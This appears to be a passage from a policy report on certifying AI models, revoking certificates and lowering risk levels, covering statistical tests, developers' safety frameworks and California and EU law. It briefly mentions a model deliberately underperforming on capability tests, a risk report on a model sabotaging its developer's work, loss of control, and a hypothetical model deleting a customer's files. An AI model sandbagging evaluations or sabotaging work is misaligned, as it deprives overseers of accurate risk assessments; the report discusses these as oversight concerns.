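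A result shows that the model is unchanged only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, so an undecided result doesn't show this. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Facchini's data could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations for only five of GPT-4.1's nine effects. A certification body that treats "no significant difference" as proof of stability would reward small tests, because they rarely find significant differences.

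### Conditions, triggers and expiry

If a certifier waits for proof of sustained change, the certificate stays in force in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues propose the opposite default, in which a certificate lapses automatically when a key assumption fails. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Under their proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing factors such as a company's safety culture at intervals, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing factors such as settings.

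For Larch, the key assumptions might be that customers receive version 2.1 with its original safety filter and without access to the open internet. If the provider replaced the filter, the certificate would lapse even if nobody had shown that Larch was more dangerous. Choosing which assumptions are key is difficult. If every infrastructure change counted, OpenAI's models could lose their certificates several times a year, mostly for changes that made no difference. A more practical rule would require a side-by-side test within a few days of a minor change and suspend the certificate immediately only after a major one.

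Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, lists four grounds for suspending or revoking a certificate:

- a material incident occurs;
- the original evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete;
- the system changes beyond its approved scope;
- the regulator changes its thresholds.

Only the third ground requires the system to have changed. Under the fourth, a model can lose its certificate even if it behaves exactly as it did when it passed. The public record of a revocation should therefore state the ground, so that customers know whether the model got worse or the rule got stricter.

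Saparning's certificates also expire on a fixed date, and the system suspends or revokes them automatically if a score falls below its threshold. For dangerous uses, the lower end of the score's confidence interval has to clear the threshold too. That requirement is sensible for granting a certificate, but afterwards it can make a model lose one just because a re-test was small. Suppose a model scores 85 against a threshold of 80. A large test with a margin of error of 3 points puts the lower end at 82, which passes. A smaller re-test with the same score and a margin of 7 points puts it at 78, and the model loses its certificate. Saparning doesn't set a number of tests a model must fail before this happens, which would guard against the problem.

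### How fast should a certificate decay?

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would let certificates weaken gradually. In this proposal, AI agents may handle larger sums of money if they score well on tests of robustness, such as following rules under pressure. Any change to an agent's weights or architecture voids its certificate. If nothing changes, its score still falls with time:

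effective score = certified score × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since certification and λ is the decay rate. An agent loses a level when its effective score falls below the level's threshold, which happens after ln(certified score / threshold) / λ. If the threshold is 0.80, the certificate lasts this long:

| Certified score | λ = 1% a month | λ = 2% a month | λ = 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2.5 months | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
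| 0.90 | 11.8 months | 5.9 months | 2.4 months |
| 1.00 | 22.3 months | 11.2 months | 4.5 months |

The formula sensibly lets a model that passed comfortably go longer without a re-test than one that barely passed. But the result depends heavily on λ, and Baxi gives neither a value nor data for choosing one. Baxi also describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, whereas the formula makes it fast at first and slower later. At 2% a month, a score of 0.90 loses 0.018 in the first month and 0.014 in the thirteenth.

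Facchini's results show that setting the rate from two dates would be misleading. GPT-4.1's elite advantage shrank over the year by the equivalent of about 2% a month. It then stayed level for five weeks, and Fable 5.1's grew. Served models probably change in steps, when a provider modifies them, and a step can go in either direction.

A better assumption would be that the chance of an unnoticed change grows with time. To estimate that chance, evaluators would have to repeat the same test on many certified models at short intervals and count how often the results moved beyond the margin. Suppose they followed 20 models for five months, 100 model-months in all, and found two material changes. The estimated rate would be 2% per model per month, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%. Even after this fairly large project, evaluators could not tell whether a certificate should last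 weeks or years. They would also need separate estimates for different kinds of model, because a model with public weights on a customer's own computers changes only when the customer changes it.

A certificate can also become less reliable even if the model hasn't changed, because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks. A certifying body could estimate this effect by attacking a stored model every few months with the newest public techniques. Until such data exist, a decay curve looks more precise than it is, and a plain expiry date would be easier to defend.

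Baxi adds random spot checks, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one. Developers can't prepare specially for a check because they don't know when it will happen. But an agent that fails one check drops to a lower level immediately, so an unlucky result has the same effect as a real decline.

### Checking often without more false alarms

Monthly tests that each have a small chance of a false alarm will eventually produce one, and Larch's risk over a year was 45%. The same problem arises when evaluators keep adding to one set of results and retest the total as it grows. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if they look once, at a sample size they chose in advance. If they look after each of 5 equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With 10 looks it is about 19%, with 20 about 25%, and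 with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain.

A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check than a single test would, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays within the limit. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets at fair odds that the model no longer deserves its level. If the model does deserve it, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of it ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. The certifying body can therefore check the total after every test attempt and act once it reaches €20, with a false alarm risk at or below 5% however long it continues.

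A running likelihood ratio can serve as the gambler's total. Each harmful output multiplies it by a number above 1, and each harmless one by a number slightly below 1. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s works this way. A borderline model may need more attempts than in a fixed-size test, but a clearly dangerous model can fail within a few.

### Testing only where two versions disagree

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses sequential testing to decide whether an update has made a model worse. The old and new versions answer the same requests, and the method gives one of two verdicts. "Safe" means that the new version's error rate is less than a chosen tolerance above the old version's, and "regression" means that it is higher by any amount. The chance of ever giving a false verdict stays below a set limit, such as 5%, even if someone checks the results after every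 request.

The verdicts "safe" and "regression" can both be correct, for example when the tolerance is 1 percentage point and an update is half a point worse. The method then gives whichever verdict the evidence supports first. A certifying body would have to decide beforehand whether such a small regression should affect the certificate.

The method saves work because two versions that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. Such a request can't contribute to the difference between them. Suppose two versions answer 10,000 requests and disagree on 50. Even if the new version is wrong on all 50 and the old one right, its error rate on those requests is only 0.5 points higher. If the tolerance is 1 point, the update passes without anyone looking up a correct answer. (The real method also allows for chance in which requests happened to arrive.)

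If the old and new versions disagree on 400 of 10,000 requests, evaluators have to find the correct answers for some of those 400. Perhaps only the old version is right on 150, only the new version is right on 130, and both are wrong on 120. The new version is then worse by 20 requests, or 0.2 percentage points. Evaluators can estimate this difference by labeling a random sample of the disagreements and weighting each one by the sampling rate, so if they check one in four, each counts as four.

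Evaluators must choose which answers to check without regard to how those answers turned out. If they add an answer to the sample because a customer complained about it, the estimate becomes biased and the guarantee no longer holds. The report that Larch had deleted a customer's files could therefore justify starting a test, but it should not count as part of the test's random sample.

Balachandran tried the method several times on each of 715 pairs of old and new classifiers for text, documents and images. The correct answers were already known, so every verdict could be checked. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 tests of acceptable updates needed no labels. In the 163 where the versions disagreed too often for this shortcut, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for the same statistical test with every request labelled. The method raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 runs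 on updates that made a model at least 2 points worse, and no false alarms in 2,406 runs on updates that did no harm.

The amount of disagreement between versions of a classifier was a poor guide to harm, so telling a harmless change from a damaging one requires checking their answers against the correct ones. Storing the classifier's weights with less precision usually changed almost nothing. Another way of shrinking it, which an engineer might also assume is safe, made the versions disagree on 15% of items and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

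Further tests used 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. The method caught serious regressions in about 92% of runs, again without a false alarm. However, the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the models only sorted texts into categories. The method also did worse when the mix of requests kept shifting. In the harshest such trial, its running interval missed the moving average it was compared with in about 16% of cases. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests cut this to 6.5%.

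Frontier models mostly write free text, and two versions rarely write exactly the same thing. Nearly every request would then count as a disagreement, so the method would save almost no labeling. Balachandran's guarantee also excludes tests in which an AI judge scores open-ended answers. The method could still help where the outcome is a definite action, such as Larch deleting a protected file. Even there, evaluators testing for a rare harm would need at least 30,000 requests on which the two versions never disagreed to confirm a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 without labels.

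### Many updates in a row

Each update needs a new test, and every test adds to the risk of a false verdict. If ten tests each have a 5% chance of a false verdict, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Balachandran instead divides a total 5% chance among all future updates, giving the kth update's test a share proportional to 1/k². The first test gets about 3.0%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and the tenth 0.03%. Some of the 5% always remains for another update, and the tenth test needs only about twice as many labels as the first.

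This budget limits false verdicts, but Larch can still keep getting worse even if every verdict is correct. If the tolerance is 1 point and each of ten updates raises Larch's error rate by 0.9 points, all ten can correctly pass as safe while the error rate rises by 9 points in total. To prevent this, evaluators should compare each update with the originally certified version as well as with the version it replaces. The provider would have to keep the original version available for as long as the certificate lasts, but all the notice periods that Facchini found are shorter than a year.

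## When developers may lower a model's risk level

A developer may want to lower a model's high risk level because new evidence is reassuring, customers dislike the safeguards, or rivals offer the same abilities without them. Doing so would relax the safeguards, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies describe in some detail how a model reaches a higher risk level, but neither contains a procedure for lowering that level.

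### Who decides, and on what evidence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The same two people could presumably lower a model's risk level this way. The next Risk Report would have to discuss any notable change in safeguards and how it affects risk.

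Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, Anthropic could therefore relax the biological safeguards on a less capable model without one. Its strict terms for reviewers would suit such a decision well. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve them. They see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements.

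The policy rules out some relaxations. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic may change individual measures as long as the protections remain at least as strong overall.

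Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who can also decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision. The group may conclude that a model is below a threshold if its automated test scores stay under limits set in advance, but it also considers the rest of the evidence. It may ask for an independent expert opinion but does not have to. OpenAI re-evaluates a model when its abilities grow or the conditions of use change significantly, but the framework does not schedule a re-evaluation for a model that turns out to be less dangerous than expected.

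In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal obligations but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Under this definition, a model that lacks any one of those capabilities is below the level. A developer seeking to lower a model's level could therefore focus on showing that one capability is missing, although that would still be hard to prove. METR compared the policies of twelve developers,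 including Google DeepMind, and identified nine common elements, which include capability thresholds and conditions for halting development but not rules for lowering a model's level.

### Relaxing the rules without new evidence about the model

A developer may also reduce its safeguards in response to a competitor. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but they could still fall as that developer's do. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Trust when a comparison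 with other developers' models is a major part of a decision to go ahead.

Competitors have less influence on the risk level itself because the companies compare their models with a fixed baseline. For its High biological level, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats uses a baseline without generative AI. A model can therefore stay above a threshold even after every competitor has caught up. Fixed baselines avoid the weakness of Anthropic's jailbreak scale, on which a finding becomes less serious as other models improve.

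A developer can also move the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an early form of autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards because it concluded that the abilities it had originally specified did not require them. In July 2026 it clarified that a model does not cross its threshold for automated AI research if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research.

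Some of these changes may be improvements, since a threshold written before anyone understood a danger may be too high or too low. But they can also let a company apply weaker safeguards to a model that is as capable as before. Anthropic logs its changes and requires its board to approve them, a stricter process than it uses to decide that a particular model is below a threshold. As with a revocation, the public notice should give the reason, whether new evidence, a new threshold or competition.

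### Claude Opus 4 and the protections that stayed

Precautionary classification means applying the safeguards of a higher risk level before establishing that a model has reached it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, made this the default. To keep a model under the weaker ASL-2 standard, the company had to do four things:

- map the most likely and most serious ways that someone could misuse the model;
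- produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not draw out useful results, even with the model's safety training removed;
- forecast how much further training and better techniques might improve the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not do all this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that a model might remain neither demonstrably close to the threshold nor safely below it for a long time.

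Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its announcement, the company called the step provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's (2026) public log of policy updates records no such removal, and in version 3.4 of the policy the company promises equal or stronger protections for models above the corresponding threshold.

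Ruling out a danger has also become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developer's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Publishing such a report is a sensible response to doubt because it provides some of the protection of a higher level without requiring the company to settle the classification.

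### GPT-6 Astra: from possible to Critical

OpenAI followed a similar course with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company was already planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. The next level, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a goal.

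On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the day before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, making it the company's first model at that level. The precaution had lasted 25 days, and OpenAI's later evidence supported it.

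The framework's guideline for the Critical level is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The framework has no rule for cases where OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached that level. OpenAI therefore chose a middle course in early August. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have required a developer with the same doubt to treat the threshold as crossed.

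If the later tests had been reassuring, OpenAI would have had no written standard for deciding when to lift the precautions. A developer could avoid this by publishing the conditions for ending a precautionary classification when it announces the classification. The conditions should name the test, the required result, the outside evaluator and the date of the next review.

### A biology trial that found no significant difference

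The thresholds for biological weapons depend partly on whether AI helps inexperienced people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

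In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, and a developer might cite this result as proof that AI does not help novices.

The trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI, because so few people finished that even a large effect would usually go undetected. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and the upper end would mean that AI roughly doubled the rate. If AI really had doubled it, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

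Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI reducing the chance of success by a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as these numbers suggest, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it at least doubled the chance of success.

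The trial provides some reassurance because it suggests that a fivefold or tenfold increase on a typical task is unlikely. But it could not support a claim that AI makes no meaningful difference. It is also weak evidence about later models, which may be more capable.

### What an equivalence test would need

An ordinary significance test assumes that AI makes no difference, and in a small trial that assumption easily survives. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that AI makes an unacceptable difference. For a relaxation only an increase in danger matters, so the test can be one-sided:

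relax only if the upper end of the interval for the uplift is below M

The uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and the margin, M, is the largest acceptable uplift. The pooled result from the biology trial fails if M is 2, because its interval extends to 2.62, but passes if M is 3. Evaluators have to set the margin before they see the data, or the developer could choose one that the result satisfies.

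The margin also has to reflect the harm at stake. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance of making a dangerous virus matters less than doubling a one-in-ten chance, so evaluators should state the acceptable success rate with AI as well as the ratio.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × 2(1 − p) / (p × (ln M)²)

Here p is the success rate without AI, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number 7.85 corresponds to a 2.5% chance of passing a model whose uplift equals the margin and an 80% chance of passing one that makes no difference.

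| Margin (M) | People per group if 6.6% succeed without AI | People per group if 30% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 180 | about 30 |
| 2 | about 460 | about 80 |
| 1.5 | about 1,350 | about 220 |
| 1.25 | about 4,460 | about 740 |

With a margin of 2, a test of the whole sequence of tasks would need about 460 people per group, about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If AI does help a little, multiplying success by 1.2, the test would need about 780 per group. Evaluators can test fewer people by measuring easier intermediate steps, but then they also have to show that success at those steps predicts success at the whole task.

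Careless work makes an equivalence test easier to pass. If participants in the AI group barely use the model, or use it badly, the two groups will look alike even if the model could have helped a great deal. A third group with an expert coach would help detect this problem. If even the coached novices do no better than the others, the trial cannot detect useful help, and its reassuring result about AI should not count. Evaluators should also give participants a version of the model without safeguards and train them to use it well, because the claim is about how much the model could help a determined attacker.

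Developers do not always need a trial to lower a model's risk level. If evaluators find that leaked answers inflated the scores that led to a high risk level, they can correct the scores and repeat the assessment. Correcting the scores removes the original reason for the high risk level, but the developer still needs evidence that the model is below the threshold.

### How easy should relaxation be?

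One argument for making safeguards easy to relax is that they can disrupt users' work. OpenAI wants its advisory group to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would choose whichever adequate interim safeguards least changed its customers' experience. Over-blocking can also affect safety, since OpenAI, like Moussouris in the Fable 5 case, wants defenders to use such models to find flaws before attackers do. Similarly, Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in 2024 because it thought they might be too conservative for the actual danger.

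Developers also need a reason to classify models early. If a risk level can never be lowered, a precautionary classification becomes permanent, and a company may prefer to wait for proof. Opus 4 and Astra both got stronger safeguards because their developers acted while still unsure of the risk. This is a good reason to let developers lower a model's level, but the standard for doing so can be demanding. As long as companies know the standard in advance, they will know how to reverse a mistaken classification.

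Commercial pressure is the main argument on the other side. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit, and the researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the industry. The scores involve some judgement and describe written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

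Anthropic's history partly supports the warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with narrower ones that depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That argument, if true, is a reason to accept more risk, but it does not show that a model is less dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism, that OpenAI's framework generally does not specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

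Another danger is that testers fail to draw out all of a model's abilities. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to measure them as a lower bound. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A model might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do.

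Developers can resolve much of the conflict by treating over-blocking separately from the risk level. A company can retrain a classifier that rejects too many harmless requests, check that it still stops the dangerous ones, and leave the level unchanged. Anthropic's promise to keep its protections at least as robust already allows this. Lowering the level is a larger step and should require a stricter test, with a margin fixed in advance and reviewers who have no financial interest in the result. If the model passes, the developer could first remove safeguards for a small group of vetted users, and restore them if monitoring or better testing revealed a danger the evaluators had missed.

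## Californian and EU rules on withdrawing certificates

California and the European Union have both passed laws on independent assessment of AI. Developers must obey these laws even when they disagree with the result, whereas they can rewrite their own policies. A Californian regulator will be able to withdraw an evaluator's official status. In the EU, an assessor can withdraw an AI system's certificate, and the European Commission can order a powerful model off the market. Neither law specifies how many evaluations a model must fail, or how badly, before these powers can be used.

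### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a class of approved evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, defines them as AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated for their expertise in assessing risks and choosing suitable tests. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must cover six grounds:

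- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

All six grounds in SB 813 for revoking the designation of an independent verification organization (IVO) concern the IVO itself. An IVO that leaked a dangerous jailbreak could lose its designation while the model it had tested stayed on sale. The bill creates no certificate for a model and therefore no test for revoking one. It also disclaims any state endorsement of a model, and developers do not have to hire an IVO.

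Companies may still want an audit in case someone sues them. If a plaintiff claims that a model caused harm, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor, although the summary calls the phrase unclear. The audits that the law defines examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. They need not measure a model's behaviour, and a company with good controls can still have a model with a high harm rate.

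The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting these audits in California. They may not review their own earlier work, and their reports must describe the results, the supporting documentation and the audit's limitations. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but this does not affect the audited model either.

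### How model certification dropped out of the bill

A spring 2025 version of SB 813 would have created a certificate, which the final law does not include. The state's Attorney General would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a legal defence.

The bill centred on a public commission by the time the state Senate passed it in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). As described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the commission would have set a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for safer systems. IVOs would have had to be able to verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level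 of risk, and to decide whether it needed monitoring or periodic reassessment. This comes close to certifying a model's safety level, but even this version of the bill had procedures only for disciplining auditors.

The reasons for these changes are partly inferred. The legal defence was easy to criticise because a private body's certificate could have defeated an injured person's claim. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the commission, arguing that seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also asked which rules of notice, evidence and judicial review would govern the commission's standards. The committee's staff suggested moving more of the work into an existing agency or using expert working groups, and the enacted law does both. Without the commission and its advanced standard, IVOs had no state safety standard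 to certify a model against.

### The September order and the November report

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up both laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) correctly describes SB 813 as a framework for "certifying independent verification organizations" (IVOs), since the evaluator holds the certificate. The agency originally had until January 2028 to write its IVO criteria and suspension procedures, but now has until 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the auditor register.

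The order also asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend stronger rules by 16 November, and they have done so. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents their report, which calls for mandatory testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Under the proposals, IVOs would need a licence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The state might also assign IVOs to developers, which would give IVOs less incentive to please their clients.

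The report goes further than either law by proposing that officials be able to halt the model itself. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency, they could do so on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards.

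This would be a suspension with better safeguards than the federal order against Fable 5 had. However, "compelling evidence" is not one of the usual standards of proof in Californian courts, which mostly choose between "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) and the stricter "clear and convincing evidence". Even the lower standard may be too high for a reversible order against an imminent catastrophe, since officials might reasonably act on a 10% chance. The state has no such power until legislators pass a bill, which they can introduce from 7 December.

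### Certificates under Article 44 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates certificates for some high-risk AI systems. Notified bodies, which are independent assessors authorised by member states, issue these certificates and can withdraw them. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and identifying people by their faces. Providers assess most of the listed systems themselves, including hiring tools, so those systems have no certificate to withdraw.

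Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the listed uses. The notified body can renew it for a similar period after a new assessment. A provider that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired, though changes planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, whichever is proportionate to the problem. The provider can avoid this by correcting the fault before a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must be able to appeal.

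The chance to correct a fault reduces the harm from false revocation, because a provider that disputes a finding may still prefer a quick repair to a long argument. It also lets a faulty system keep its full certificate during the repair. For serious faults, a notified body could set a deadline of a few days, and a national authority can separately order the provider to fix the system or take it off the market.

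Article 44 does not specify what evidence a notified body needs to make a finding. One body could act on a single failed test while another waited for three, and both could claim to have followed the law.

These provisions will have little effect for some time. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments effective from 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

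### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

A frontier model sold for general use gets no certificate under the Act. Instead, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

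Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

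Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is a harsher measure, but read literally, the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer test. EU law's general principle of proportionality would probably narrow this gap, because a court would expect stronger reasons for a recall than for a new safeguard.

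Developers also have a right to be heard, under rules that the Act borrows from EU product law. An authority normally has to give a developer at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case it can act first, but it then has to hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

### When two accredited evaluators disagree

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter suggesting that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Disagreement will become more common if developers follow this advice.

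Suppose that two accredited evaluators each test Larch, whose grade B allows a harm rate of 2%:

| Evidence | Harmful outcomes | Measured harm rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Second evaluator | 4 of 200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Both together | 14 of 400 | 3.5% | 2.1% to 5.8% |

The first evaluator would fail Larch and the second would probably pass it, but chance alone could easily produce the difference between their results. If both used the same kinds of request and the same scorer, it is reasonable to pool the results, and the pooled interval lies just above the limit. A body that requires two failures would leave the grade in place, while one that pools the evidence would have grounds to withdraw it.

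In California, no one would have to act. No certificate is at stake, and SB 813 does not require the two IVOs to compare results or tell the agency that they disagree. Their annual reports cover their methods, funding and governance, but need not include the results for each model. The developer could publicise the favourable audit and not disclose the other. If someone later sued, both audits could be relevant, provided the plaintiff learned of the unfavourable one. The agency might ask whether one evaluator was incompetent, although two competent evaluators can get these results.

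If Larch were part of a high-risk system with an EU certificate, the notified body that issued the certificate would decide. The Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient assessor, because a provider must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also share relevant information about negative results with others that assess similar systems. But the issuing body does not have to accept another body's finding or order a third test.

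Under the Act, if one country's authority restricts a system and another's objects within three months, the Commission must decide whether the restriction was justified, normally within six months of learning about it. This procedure ensures a final decision but does not specify how the Commission should combine two conflicting harm rates.

For a general-purpose model, the Commission could run its own evaluation and weigh it against the other two. A third evaluation is most useful if it is larger than the first two and uses new test items.

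### What the laws leave to standards

Both laws use technical standards to supply detail they leave out. California's agency must consider existing national and international standards when it writes the IVO criteria. In the EU, if a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The most relevant existing standard is ISO/IEC 17065, from 2012, which covers bodies that certify products of all kinds. Once such a body has substantiated a failure to meet the requirements, it must decide on a suitable action, such as monitoring the product more closely or narrowing, suspending or withdrawing the certificate. The standard does not specify how many tests it takes to substantiate a failure, and one number would hardly suit every kind of product it covers.

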